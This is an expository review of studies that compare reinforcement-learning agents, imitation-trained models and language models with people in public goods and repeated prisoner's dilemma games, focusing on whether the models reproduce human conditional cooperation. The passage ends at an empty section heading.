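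In a risky version of the video game Pong, partners could gain by cheating an agent that watches only its own rewards. In the ordinary version, a player who scores gains 1 point and the opponent loses 2, so cooperating means knocking the ball gently back and forth. In the risky version, the opponent loses 20 points, but only one time in ten. The average loss is the same, but the agent may go a long time without losing any points to a cheating partner. In games of 1,000 steps, its partners earned 5.7 points more by cheating than by cooperating. Partners of an agent that simulates the future earned 2.5 points less by cheating than by cooperating.

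People also blame others for bad luck. Peysakhovich and Lerer describe an experiment by Fiery Cushman and colleagues in which one person chose between two dice, one likely to split some money fairly and the other likely to split it unfairly. People's reactions depended heavily on how the die fell rather than on which die the person had chosen. Intentions also mattered little in the Prague experiment, so a rule based on outcomes may be closer to human behaviour than the more sophisticated one. But Peysakhovich and Lerer did not compare their agents with people.

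### A reward for matching

Both of these agents have only two settings. Most people in public goods games adjust how much they give, and Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, tried to train agents that could do so too. They added a term to the reward of some agents, which they call imitators:

− (imitator's niceness − other agent's niceness)²

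Niceness is a running score of how much an agent has helped others, in which older actions count for less. If the other agent's score is 5 and the imitator's is 3, the imitator's reward term is −4 before scaling. It is also −4 if the imitator's score is 7, so the imitator loses reward for being either more or less nice than the other agent.

In one version, the researchers defined niceness themselves. In Cleanup, a five-player game, pollution builds up in a river and stops apples from growing in an orchard. Players earn points only by eating apples, but somebody has to leave the orchard to clean the river. Niceness here is the number of a player's recent cleaning actions.

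In the other version, the imitator had to learn which actions were nice. It estimated its future reward in each situation, and again after each possible action of the other agent. The difference measured how much that action helped or harmed the imitator. In Coins, this difference averaged −0.35 when the other agent took a coin of the wrong colour and was close to zero when it took one of its own colour or none.

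Eccles and colleagues put one selfish learner in a group with four imitators. In Cleanup, the selfish learner began to lead trips to the river, and several imitators followed. These groups cleaned more and earned far more than groups of selfish learners. The learner was still selfish and cleaned because its followers would then clean too. Some free riders in Zurich may have given in their ordinary decisions for the same reason. When Eccles and colleagues put several copies of this trained leader together without imitators and let them keep learning, cleaning soon declined.

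Agents rewarded for doing what the leader would do in the same position, but not for matching its niceness, did no better than selfish agents.

Eccles and colleagues checked whether imitators were responding to the leader by training another program to predict every agent's moves and measuring how strongly the program linked one agent to another. When the researchers defined niceness themselves, the link from leader to imitator was 0.97, compared with 0.27 between selfish agents. When the imitators learned niceness, the link was only 0.35, which is weaker evidence that they followed the leader.

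In Coins, the imitators cooperated less well than the agent that switches between policies. Eccles and colleagues think a clean switch is easier for a partner to learn from than a gradual adjustment. They also suggest that a group in which everyone matches everyone else would resemble human public goods games more than a group with one leader and four followers does.

### Inequality and reputation as rewards

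Researchers can also base rewards on economists' theories of social motives. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018), Edward Hughes and colleagues modelled a reward on Fehr and Schmidt's utility function for inequality aversion, and found that it improved cooperation.

The formula suggests why. Suppose the agent keeps a running total of everyone's apples. Another apple is worth only 1 − β to it when it is ahead of all the others, because eating widens its lead, and 1 + α when it is behind them all. An agent that has eaten more than its share therefore gives up less by going to clean the river. Learners also connect an action more easily with an immediate consequence, and the penalty for being ahead arrives as soon as the agent eats, whereas a dirty river reduces the supply of apples only later.

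In games where players can fine each other, dislike of being behind can instead lead an agent to punish free riders, even when it doesn't expect to earn any points by doing so. If a fine costs 1 point and takes 50 from its target, an agent that is far behind everyone else gains from fining one of them whenever its α is above about 0.09.

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (McKee, Hughes et al., 2021) used a reward of the same form but compared how much agents cleaned instead of how much they earned. An agent lost about 2.7 points for each unit its recent cleaning fell below the group's average, and about 0.18 points for each unit above it. The larger penalty represents a concern for reputation, and the smaller one represents a dislike of being taken advantage of.

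Unlike the other researchers, they ran the same kind of game with people. In London, 120 participants in groups of five played Cleanup for money under two conditions. In the identifiable condition, each player had a different colour, and bars on the screen showed how much everyone had cleaned. In the anonymous condition, the other players looked alike, and players saw only their own bar. The agents in the anonymous condition could track only the cleaning near them.

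| Group average | People, anonymous | People, identifiable | Agents, anonymous | Agents, identifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning (steps) | 337 | 396 | 299 | 422 |
| Points earned | 982 | 1,227 | 339 | 604 |
| Separate territories in the river (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Turn-taking (0 to 1) | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

All four measures moved in the same direction for agents as for people, but by different amounts. Being identifiable raised cleaning by 18% among people and 41% among agents, and raised turn-taking nearly five times as much among agents as among people. The people played longer rounds in which apples grew back faster, which explains some of the difference in points but probably not all of these gaps.

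McKee and colleagues do not describe fitting the model to the human data or explain how they chose the two penalties. Curve-fitting therefore does not explain why the model's results match the human data in direction. But the increase in cleaning follows almost directly from a reward that penalizes agents for cleaning less than others they can see.

Turn-taking is a better test because the reward has no term for it, but I doubt that it is as independent a prediction as it looks. In the agents' running score, cleaning loses half its weight after about 23 steps of a 1,000-step game. To keep up with the group, an agent must therefore return to the river repeatedly, and if all five do so, they will tend to alternate and to overlap.

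The comparison also leaves open whether reputation motivated the people. They reported more concern about what others thought of their cleaning when they were identifiable than when they were not (4.0 versus 1.8 on a seven-point scale). But the bars also showed them how much everyone else was cleaning, which a conditional cooperator needs to know. McKee and colleagues established a match in group outcomes but did not measure how each person's cleaning changed in response to the others'.

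### Learners among fixed conditional cooperators

A more recent simulation adds no social reward. *Evolution of cooperation in a bimodal mixture of conditional cooperators* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2025) placed 10,000 players on a grid, where each played a prisoner's dilemma with four neighbours. Some players were fixed conditional cooperators, who cooperated whenever the number of cooperators among their neighbours reached a threshold. The rest used Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a table of estimates of the long-run reward for each action in each situation. It usually picks the action with the higher estimate, then corrects that estimate based on what it earned. Here the situation was the number of cooperators, from zero to five, among the agent and its four neighbours.

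With no fixed players, about 47% of these selfish learners cooperated. This is compatible with the failure of independent learners because the temptation to defect was small. Each player received 1 for mutual cooperation and 1.1 for defecting against a cooperator, while a lone cooperator lost 0.1. Since the learners gave the next round a weight of 0.9, by the earlier reasoning cooperating is worthwhile if 0.9 × 1.1 × *d* > 0.1, or when *d* is above about 0.1 instead of 0.45. When Zhao and colleagues raised the temptation from 0.1 to about 0.18, all the learners defected.

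The effect of fixed conditional cooperators depended on their threshold for cooperating. Adding more of them raised cooperation when the threshold was two or less and lowered it when the threshold was four. With a threshold of three, the fixed players all ended up defecting on their own, but cooperation peaked when they made up about 30% of the population. The learners cooperated often enough to get the fixed players to cooperate, because this brought higher rewards in the long run. When there were too many fixed players to win over, the learners stopped doing this.

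In another version, every player followed the fixed rule with a certain probability each round and otherwise used its own learned table. With a threshold of three, cooperation fell abruptly from about 75% to 25% when that probability reached 0.33, and disappeared at 0.41.

Zhao and colleagues write that Q-learners cooperate in cooperative surroundings, defect in hostile ones and sometimes free ride when almost everyone cooperates. They compare this free riding to the behaviour of the hump-shaped contributors in Zurich, but their own simulations only partly support the comparison. When the fixed players had low thresholds, learners cooperated less as more of these players surrounded them, because such neighbours cooperate almost regardless of what the learner does. When the threshold was three, however, the learned tables favoured defecting with up to two cooperators in the neighbourhood and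 cooperating with four or five. Cooperation in that case rises with the number of cooperators and shows no hump. Much of the evidence for a hump comes from earlier simulations that they cite.

The tables also count the learner among the cooperators if its own last action was to cooperate. Four cooperators can therefore mean that the learner and three neighbours cooperated, or that all four neighbours cooperated and the learner defected. The tables match neither a contribution schedule, which depends only on what the others do, nor the moody rule, which treats these two cases very differently.

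### What these agents would write in a contribution table

None of these papers reports a contribution schedule for its agents, but the agents' rules suggest what one would look like in the Zurich game. The agents that switch policies would give nothing until the others gave enough, then give everything. The learned tables in the 2025 simulation have a similar threshold, although players there could only cooperate or defect, so partial matching was impossible.

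Under the reputation reward, the agent gains 0.6 for each token it holds back but loses 2.7, if the penalty works as stated. It would therefore match the others' contributions exactly in every row, which few of the Zurich students did.

The imitators' squared penalty has the same form as the norm model's penalty for giving too little, so it would have the same flaw of leaving a fixed gap no matter how much the others gave.

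Reinforcement learning can produce agents that respond to others, whether researchers write the condition for cooperating themselves, reward matching, or leave selfish learners with a weak enough temptation to defect. None of the resulting rules matches the common human pattern of giving about half of what others give. A mixture of agents with different thresholds could still give, on average, half a unit more for each extra unit others give. It would then reproduce the human average even though no single agent in it responds as most of the people behind that average do.

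## The view that models trained on human data reproduce human cooperation

Researchers can also train a model on what people do without deciding why they do it. People may match what others give because they want to be fair, misread the payoffs or follow a habit. Their recorded choices show this matching whatever the reason, so a model that learns to reproduce those choices should also match what others give. Anyone who only wants to forecast how people would react to a new rule may not need to know why they match.

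Some researchers train models directly on records of people playing games. Others describe a game to a language model, assuming its training text already contains enough about how people cooperate.

Whether either approach succeeds depends on which features of human behavior the model has to match. Suppose that half the people in an experiment give 20 tokens and half give nothing. A model that always gives 10 matches the mean, and one that gives 20 or 0 with equal probability also matches the distribution. If both people and the model give more when the return is higher, the model matches a treatment effect too. But a model can do all this without reacting to the rest of its group. To match people's response rule, it must also give more after others give more, and by about as much as people do.

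### Copying recorded play

In imitation learning, a model learns to predict what a person did next from the situation they faced. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) used this method to simulate players of a ten-round public goods game with groups of four and the usual return of 0.4. In most of their games one player received 10 coins per round and the other three received fewer, and a referee could divide the pool unequally.

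Each simulated player was a small neural network with a memory of earlier rounds. In every round, it received all four players' endowments, last contributions and payouts, and output a probability for each contribution from 0 to 10 coins. The training penalty was the negative logarithm of the probability the network had assigned to the person's actual choice. This penalty would be about 2.4 per round if the network assigned all 11 options the same probability, and about 0.7 if it assigned the actual choice a probability of one half.

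The training data came from more than 4,000 people. A preprint of *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022) reports 4,809 games, about a fifth of them with equal endowments. Koster and colleagues checked the networks' predictions on 384 new people, but they also used those people's choices to select the networks' settings, so the test was not fully independent.

In a harder test of the simulated players, Koster and colleagues trained an AI system to find a rule for dividing the pool that those players would vote for. New groups of people then played under this rule and a rival one, and voted on which to play again.

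| Rival rule for dividing the pool | Votes for the AI-designed rule |
|---|---|
| Equal shares | 66.2% |
| In proportion to coins given | 60.8% |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's endowment given | 54.5% |
| Designed with self-interested simulated players | 57.2% |

In a tournament among the simulated players, dividing the pool in proportion to the fraction of their endowment each player gave had beaten all the other simple rules. Among people, it was also the hardest of the three simple rules to beat. The simulation therefore got a treatment effect right by predicting which rules people would like.

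The last row of the table compares human data with theory. The simulated self-interested players started from a random level of generosity, then adjusted their contributions to earn more, taking the others' contributions as given. If the pool is shared equally, such players give less every round regardless of what the others do. The rule designed using these simulated players paid out mainly to the three poorer players. When real people played under it, the richest player soon stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off.

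However, this advantage of human data disappeared when everyone had the same endowment, which is the case closest to the standard game. The rule designed with imitators got 71 of 148 votes against the rule designed with self-interested players, which is no better than chance. In this case, a designer apparently did not need players who respond to others as people do, so the votes are weak evidence that the imitators had learned such a response.

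### Forty rounds with a shared pool

*Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) makes a stronger case for imitation. In the game it studies, a planner hands out units from a pool of 200 to four players, who each decide how much to return. Returned units grow by 40%, so the pool lasts if everyone keeps no more than about 29% of what they receive. The game ends for everyone if the pool runs out.

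The imitators were trained on 537 games and then played whole simulated games of 40 rounds. This is harder than predicting one choice at a time because what one imitator returns changes the pool and what the other three learn in the next round, so small errors can build up.

They compared the simulated games with games played by new groups of people under four planners. One planner gave everyone equal amounts, one gave more to those who had returned more, one mixed the two approaches, and one was an AI system trained on the imitators. The simulated and human distributions overlapped closely for the total that players kept, how unequal their outcomes were, how many stayed in the game and how long the pool lasted.

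The imitators also predicted how people would behave under a planner that was not in their training data. This planner rewarded players for what they returned while the pool was low, and shared more equally once the pool was nearly full. In simulations, players kept about as much in total as with the AI planner and more than with the planner that always rewarded returns. Experiments with new groups of people confirmed both predictions.

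These results show that the imitators matched the distribution of group outcomes and reproduced treatment effects, including one for a new rule. They are weaker evidence of how players respond to each other. Most of the changes a player faces in this game come from the planner, whose offers can rise or fall sharply between rounds. An imitator that had learned how people react to offers might do well even if it reacted too little to what the other players returned. Koster and colleagues also chose their four imitators from many saved versions of the network using group earnings as one criterion, which favours agreement in group outcomes.

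A direct test for conditional cooperation would hold the offer and the pool fixed, change only what the other three players had returned, and compare the imitators' next choice with people's. This would be possible because the network's inputs include every player's last return. Accurate predictions alone do not show which rule the imitators follow, because a person's own past choices often predict the next one well.

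### One model for many experiments

Both sets of imitators learned a single game. In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues built Centaur by further training Meta's language model Llama on 160 psychology experiments written out as text. The experiments included more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people, and the model learned to predict each choice from what came before it.

Centaur predicted the choices of people it had not been trained on better than existing cognitive models did. It also worked when Binz and colleagues changed an experiment's cover story or structure, and in some new kinds of task. This is good evidence that a model can learn regularities in human choice that carry over from one experiment to another.

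Centaur's score for predicting the next choice is only indirect evidence about conditional cooperation. The score depends on responses to other people only in experiments that involve other people, and then only partly. To find out whether Centaur is a conditional cooperator, researchers would need its contribution schedule, which the score does not provide.

### Language models given only the rules

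A language model without such extra training may already have learned a good deal about cooperation. Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation*, tested this on 121 two-player games that more than 500 people had played at a games festival in Barcelona. In every game, each player earned 10 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. The payoff for cooperating alone varied from 0 to 10, and the payoff for defecting alone from 5 to 15.

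They had three fairly small models, Llama, Mistral and Qwen, play each game 20 times. They then compared the models' cooperation rates with people's and with the Nash equilibrium, in which neither player could earn more by changing only their own choice.

| | Average cooperation | Correlation with people | Correlation with Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48% | – | 0.78 |
| Llama | 40% | 0.89 | 0.77 |
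| Mistral | 72% | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Qwen | 57% | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Nash equilibrium | 50% | 0.78 | – |

Llama came closest to people, and Qwen came closest to Nash play. Llama's average cooperation rate was 8 percentage points below the human average, while the Nash equilibrium's was only 2 points away, but Llama better matched how human cooperation changed from game to game. Its typical error per game was about 18 percentage points, compared with 31 for the Nash equilibrium. With only 20 plays per game, chance could account for up to 11 of Llama's 18 points.

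Since the games differ only in their payoffs, the high correlation means that Llama got many treatment effects roughly right. But only 25 of the 121 games are prisoner's dilemmas. In many of the others, cooperating is safe or earns the most whatever the other player does. Both people and Llama cooperated most when a lone cooperator would earn at least as much as a lone defector, which never happens in a prisoner's dilemma. The correlation may therefore depend heavily on games in which cooperation requires no sacrifice.

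When Cera Palatsi and colleagues asked Llama for a one-word answer, its choices looked almost random. They got the human-like pattern by asking for step-by-step reasoning and using Qwen to discard answers with errors in logic or arithmetic. They had also rewritten the instructions several times, for example to stop the models from treating the games as contests. These changes were sensible, but they make the result less of a pure prediction.

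Llama played 320 further games with payoffs outside the original range, and a plan for testing the results in an experiment with people was registered in advance. Such a test cannot reveal a rule for responding to the other player's choice, because both players choose once, at the same time, without knowing what the other has done.

Cera Palatsi and colleagues got these averages without giving the models different personalities, but matching the variety among people may be harder. They describe an earlier study in which GPT-3, when not told what to value, always chose the option with the highest total payoff. To reproduce the human choices, the researchers in that study had to mix 52% selfish agents, 32% who cared about the total and 15% who disliked inequality. They had to take those proportions from people rather than from the model.

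### Three public goods experiments

*Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Sreedhar, Cai and colleagues, 2025) simulated versions of the public goods game that researchers had already tried on people. The players were copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, each with its own memory and plans. They went one by one to a separate room and told a moderator what they would contribute.

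| Change to the game | Effect on people | Effect on the simulated players |
|---|---|---|
| Calling it the "Teamwork Game" instead of the "Taxation Game" | 60% of endowment given instead of 40% | More than 60% instead of less than 40% |
| Letting players know what others give | 6 points more | About 25 points more |
| Putting a player who has $80 with poorer players instead of equals | Gives less | 44% instead of 63% |

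The simulated players changed their contributions in the same direction as people each time. Players with $20 or $50 gave roughly the same in equal and unequal groups, as people do. The sizes of the changes were less accurate, particularly when players knew what others gave. In that case, the effect was about four times as large as in people. The samples were also small, with five simulated games in each of that comparison's two conditions.

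One objection is that the model had read about these experiments. Sreedhar and colleagues therefore tried a method that, as far as they knew, nobody had used in a public goods game. Simulated players who first read sentences such as "we are family" gave about 65% of their endowment, while those who read sentences about profit and deals gave about 30%. The sentences had affected people similarly in a different game. Sreedhar and colleagues also cite a study in which a language model's predictions for 70 social science experiments had a correlation of 0.85 with the real results. The correlation was 0.90 for unpublished experiments, which could not have been in the model's training text, so memory of particular papers cannot explain everything these models get right.

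A correct treatment effect can coexist with the wrong behaviour over time. In a five-round version, half of each group heard the game called the Teamwork Game and half heard it called the Taxation Game. The first half's contributions fell from 75% to 55% and the second half's rose from 30% to 45%. Sreedhar and colleagues interpret this as the effect of the names wearing off. But the average for the whole group went from 52.5% to 50%, so there was almost none of the usual human decline. (The comparison is imperfect because players carried their earnings into the next round, so the same percentage meant more money each time.)

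Conditional cooperators in a mixed group could produce this pattern, with generous players adjusting down and stingy ones adjusting up. So could players who drift towards giving half regardless of what others give. The condition in which players overheard each other might have distinguished these explanations, because players gave in a fixed order and the later ones knew what the earlier ones had given. But Sreedhar and colleagues compared averages, which does not show whether the later players followed the earlier ones.

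### Does the model react to its partner?

Repeated games test responses more directly because a researcher can control the partner. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 and four other models play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players earned 8 points if they both cooperated and 5 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 10 and the cooperator earned nothing.

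GPT-4 cooperated in every round with a partner that always cooperated. When another partner defected in the first of ten rounds and cooperated afterward, GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and defected in the other nine. This earned it 90 points, compared with 72 if it had forgiven the partner at once, but the partner got only 10 instead of 82.

GPT-4 was therefore a very unforgiving conditional cooperator. Its play resembled an extreme form of the moody rule, in which players who have just defected mostly defect again even if others cooperate. The result held when Akata and colleagues changed the wording, the labels and the order of the options. When they told GPT-4 in advance that the partner would defect only once, GPT-4 defected in all ten rounds, so its defection did not come from failing to predict the partner's moves.

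GPT-4 became forgiving when Akata and colleagues told it that the other player sometimes makes mistakes. People in earlier experiments had also forgiven more after being told this, so the information changed the model's response in the same direction as theirs. Matching that change is closer to matching the rule people follow than matching any average would be. However, the people were playing games without a known end, whereas GPT-4 knew there would be ten rounds.

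Akata and colleagues also had GPT-4 play with people. When they asked it to predict the other player's move before choosing its own, joint cooperation increased and more people believed they were playing with a person. But a partner can be easy to cooperate with, and seem human, without following the rule that people follow.

According to Cera Palatsi and colleagues, Mei and colleagues found that GPT-4 changed its choices in a prisoner's dilemma depending on what had happened before, much as human conditional cooperators do. It also cooperated more than the median person.

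Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, tried to compare how quickly people and models react by changing the partner's strategy in the middle of a game. The design is good, but the results are hard to use. Only ten people took part. The results table shows the model adjusting in 3.7 rounds and people in 5.4, but the introduction describes the model as slower. The payoffs also look wrong. People who cooperated 78.5% of the time reportedly earned 4.12 points on average, but if these are points per round, the game's rules allow at most 3.43.

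### Telling the model how people respond

If a model does not respond like people by default, researchers can give it descriptions of how particular people respond. In *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested which descriptions help. They used records of 616 public goods games that differed in group size, length, return, and whether players could talk, reward or punish. They built the descriptions from 366 games, each with its own design, and tested them on 250 games that had new players and used 40 new designs.

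The method has three steps:

1. A language model reads what one participant did and wrote in a game. It scores the person from 0 to 10 on up to 30 features, such as making promises or understanding the rules, and notes the evidence for each score.
2. Another language model plays simulated games, with one of these profiles in each player's instructions. Na and colleagues try out the features one at a time and keep the one that brings the simulations closest to the human games.
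3. They use that feature, without further changes, to simulate the new designs.

The top feature for public goods games was "withdrawal after adverse peer behavior". It measures how sharply a person reduces contributions after others free ride, or after a conflict or other bad experience with the group. Na and colleagues list the first Zurich experiment among the feature's sources.

The score covers roughly the downward half of conditional cooperation, in which people give less when others do. It does not measure whether the same person gives more after others have been generous. It is also broader than a contribution schedule, since an insult in the chat can count as a bad experience.

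Na and colleagues compared the results on a scale of how closely they matched a group of people. A forecast made without any knowledge of the players scores 0, and a second group of people would typically score 100.

| What the simulated players' instructions include | Score on the new designs |
|---|---|
| Withdrawal after adverse peer behavior | 65.5 |
| Every feature the record supports | 62.5 |
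| Withdrawal and understanding of the rules | 59.0 |
| General persona based on survey answers | 18.6 |
| No profile | −1.0 |
| General persona from a synthetic collection | −1.5 |
| General persona based on demographic background | −8.7 |

The leading feature beat having no profile by 66.5 points, with an uncertainty range of about 42 to 80. Its lead over the two larger profiles could be due to chance. The features that helped most on the old designs mostly helped most on the new ones too. Some plausible features, such as a person's tendency to make promises about future contributions, made the simulations less like human play.

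The second feature the procedure picked, understanding of the rules, is central to the dispute over confusion. It improved the simulations on the old designs but had no clear benefit on the new ones. This is weak evidence against the confused learners hypothesis, because the test measures what helps a particular language model play like people. When Na and colleagues used other models, different features ranked highest.

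The simulations matched the distribution of group efficiency, the share of the possible gain from cooperation that a group achieves. Leaving aside rewards and punishments, efficiency is 0 if nobody contributes and 1 if everybody gives everything. In the standard four-player game, a group in which two players give 20 tokens and two give nothing has an efficiency of 0.5, as does a group in which everyone gives 10. A simulation could therefore have the right efficiency with the wrong individual contributions. Other researchers have found language models whose averages look human but whose responses do not.

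A description of how people react to others worked best, which is still suggestive because this feature would have no obvious advantage over the others if only the general level of giving mattered. But each profile also includes quoted evidence, which for this feature can include a person's contributions before and after the others let them down. The model may have copied how those contributions changed without reacting to its simulated partners. Na and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the whole description, including the evidence, not the score alone.

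Another of their experiments shows that simulations can match people's choices overall but respond wrongly to particular payoffs. In the 11–20 game, two players each request an amount of money and receive it, with a bonus for requesting exactly one less than the other player. Na and colleagues simulated many versions with different payoffs. The best profile raised the match with the overall distribution of requests from 12.2 to 73.5. But when they compared the requests with people's choices under each set of payoffs, the simulations did better with no profile.

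The public goods result is less vulnerable to this problem because Na and colleagues compared efficiency separately for each exact design before averaging. The distributions matched, at least approximately, under rules that were not used to choose the profile.

Profiles from one kind of game did not reliably improve simulations of another. Public goods profiles improved simulations of the 11–20 game, but 11–20 profiles made public goods simulations far worse, with a score of −68.0. Profiles from a bargaining game raised the public goods score, but the gain may have been due to chance. Na and colleagues suggest that a record of many interactions reveals more about a person than a single request for money. Researchers who want to simulate a public goods game therefore have good reason to collect their human data from public goods games, and to test the simulation against human behavior again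 before using it elsewhere.

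## The view that language models match the averages but not the rule

Suppose two players cooperate in all ten rounds of a game. Both may be unconditional cooperators, or each may be ready to defect permanently once the other defects. The record is the same either way, because neither player faced a defection.

Language models may cooperate about as much as people do on average while following different rules. A simulation may then look right until a researcher changes something that exposes the difference, such as the partner, the length of the game or the option to punish.

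### Different rules behind the same record

Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, asked models directly for their rules in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with two neutrally named actions, L and R. Two cooperators earned 3 points each and two defectors earned 1 each. If only one player defected, the defector earned 5 and the cooperator earned nothing. The researchers asked each model for its move in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, repeating each question 50 times. Like the strategy method, this reveals responses to situations that may never come up in play.

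After mutual cooperation, all five models cooperated again. After a defection, they behaved very differently:

| Model | Cooperates after only its partner defected | Cooperates after only it defected | Cooperates after both defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 2% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 | 26% | 98% | 56% |

The fifth model, GPT-5, fell between Claude and Gemini and cooperated 54% of the time after it alone had defected.

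When Pal and colleagues had the models play one another and told them that the game would last at least ten rounds, every model cooperated in every round, so five different rules produced identical records. A single mistaken defection would have revealed the differences. If one of two Claude players defected once by mistake, then under the rule in the table, the other would defect in the next round while the first cooperated. They would then swap roles each round, so cooperation would settle at 50%. Two GPT-4o players would never cooperate again after the same mistake.

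Neither GPT-4o's rule nor Claude's resembles moody conditional cooperation, in which people who have just defected mostly defect again. After defecting, GPT-4o always defects again, while Claude never does when it follows its rule. But Pal and colleagues questioned only models, so a direct comparison with people has to come from other studies.

### People and models on the same network

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) compares LLM agents with the people in a large 2012 experiment. In that experiment, 625 people played on a lattice where everyone had four neighbours, and 604 played on an irregular network where people had between 2 and 16. In each round, each person chose either to cooperate with all their neighbours or to defect against all of them. Two cooperators earned 7 each, and a defector earned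 10 from a cooperator. A player earned nothing from a neighbour who defected, whichever action the player chose. People cooperated about equally on the two networks, although theory had suggested that irregular networks would encourage cooperation.

In the simulation, a separate copy of a language model took each person's place. Each copy received its neighbours' last choices and earnings, along with instructions to earn as much as possible. The instructions described the neighbours as humans, and the actions were called green and brown to make the game harder to recognise.

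Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues tested nine open-weight models, which cooperated at very different rates. They used Llama 4 for the rest of the study because its average cooperation rate was closest to that of humans. Some agreement in averages was therefore to be expected, so the comparisons they did not use to choose the model are more informative.

Llama 4's cooperation fell early and then levelled off, as people's did, and was similar on the two networks. On the lattice, its round-by-round cooperation rates correlated at 0.61 with the human ones. The correlation for changes from one round to the next was only 0.28, so the model matched the overall trend better than it matched the changes between rounds.

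The agents were also too alike. The researchers calculated what share of rounds each player cooperated in. In the reshuffled conditions below, everyone got new neighbours each round.

| Condition | People: average (standard deviation) | Agents: average (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice | 0.368 (0.170) | 0.291 (0.069) |
| Irregular network | 0.405 (0.158) | 0.314 (0.148) |
| Lattice, reshuffled | 0.292 (0.209) | 0.238 (0.047) |
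| Irregular network, reshuffled | 0.322 (0.209) | 0.361 (0.089) |

If identical players each cooperated at random 29% of the time, their cooperation rates over 50 rounds would still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.064. The agents on the lattice varied little more than that. People varied far more, presumably because some were consistently more cooperative than others.

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues compared whole populations using the Wasserstein distance. This measure ranks the people and the agents separately from least to most cooperative, then averages the gaps between those at the same rank. On the lattice, the distance was 0.101, and the difference in averages accounts for at least 0.077 of that. On the irregular network, the distance was 0.091, equal to the difference in averages, and the agents varied almost as much as the people. Some of that variation may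 come from the agents' positions, since an agent with 16 neighbours received different information from an agent with 2.

The researchers also calculated the distance between people and imaginary players who all cooperated at random at the human average rate. This distance was 0.085 on the lattice, and they conclude that chance could largely explain the variety among people there. That conclusion does not follow, because the distance would have been close to zero if people had been identical random players.

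### How the agents responded to their neighbours

A closer test is to measure how a player's chance of cooperating depends on the last choices of the player and their neighbours. Among people, this chance changed roughly linearly with the share of neighbours who had cooperated, with separate lines for players who had just cooperated and those who had just defected. The agents' chance of cooperating often changed more steeply and did not reliably follow a line.

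On the lattice, agents that had just defected were less likely to cooperate when more of their neighbours had cooperated, which is the opposite of conditional cooperation. A trial-and-error learner would behave the same way, but this does not show that Llama 4 chose its actions by trial and error.

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues measured the mismatch in two ways. The mean absolute error is the average gap between the human and simulated chances of cooperating across levels of neighbours' cooperation. The root mean square error is the square root of the average squared gap, which gives large gaps more weight. After cooperation on the lattice, the two errors were 0.388 and 0.397, or about 40 percentage points. Because they are so close, the gap must have been large at almost every level. After defection, the errors were 0.217 and 0.237.

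The paper's figures on how often players repeated their last action allow another check. On the lattice, people repeated it 64.0% of the time and agents 57.9%. In a long game, players switch from cooperating to defecting about as often as they switch back. Combined with the average cooperation rates, this implies the following:

| On the lattice | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of cooperating after cooperating | 51% | 28% |
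| Chance of cooperating after defecting | 28% | 30% |

People who had just cooperated were nearly twice as likely to cooperate next as people who had just defected. The agents' own last action made almost no difference on average, although it changed how they responded to their neighbours. Llama 4 came close to the average level of human cooperation and its decline, but it lacked the dependence on one's own last choice that gives moody conditional cooperation its name.

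### What random players repaired

There were some hints in the human experiment that a few participants had no stable strategy, so Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues replaced some agents with players who cooperated at random half the time. They focused on replacing 20% of the agents but also tried other shares. On the lattice, the errors changed as follows, with lower numbers meaning a closer match to people.

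| Measure | No random players | 20% random | 60% random | 90% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation over time (root mean square error) | 0.098 | 0.109 | 0.049 | 0.121 |
| Variety among players (Wasserstein distance) | 0.101 | 0.081 | 0.039 | 0.119 |
| Response after cooperating (root mean square error) | 0.397 | 0.255 | 0.060 | 0.035 |
| Response after defecting (root mean square error) | 0.237 | 0.180 | 0.137 | 0.181 |

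With 20% random players, the population varied more, and its round-to-round changes correlated more strongly with the human ones (0.47 instead of 0.28). Players repeated their last action 63.3% of the time, almost exactly the human rate. But the inverted slope after defection remained, and the error in cooperation over time rose slightly. On the irregular network, the distance from the human distribution also grew, from 0.091 to 0.095. When neighbours changed every round, random players mostly brought the level of cooperation closer to the human level but weakened the correlation with human cooperation over time.

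The last column shows that a low error does not mean the simulated players follow a human rule. The simulation best matched people's behaviour after cooperating when 90% of its players ignored their neighbours and acted at random. Random players cooperate half the time, and people who had just cooperated did so again about half the time, so adding random players moved the simulated curve closer to the human one. The error after defection never fell below 0.135, whatever the share of random players.

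Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues suggest that inconsistent play may be part of how people cooperate, but that noise alone cannot produce the missing rule. They do not present the mixture as a corrected model.

Several checks make it less likely that the mismatch was an accident of the set-up. Twenty repeated simulations gave consistent response curves. Randomly changing the temperature, which controls how much a model's replies vary, made little difference. Telling the model it was a high school student or giving it a gender also made little difference. A second model, Qwen3, also varied less than people did.

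### A human start and a different course

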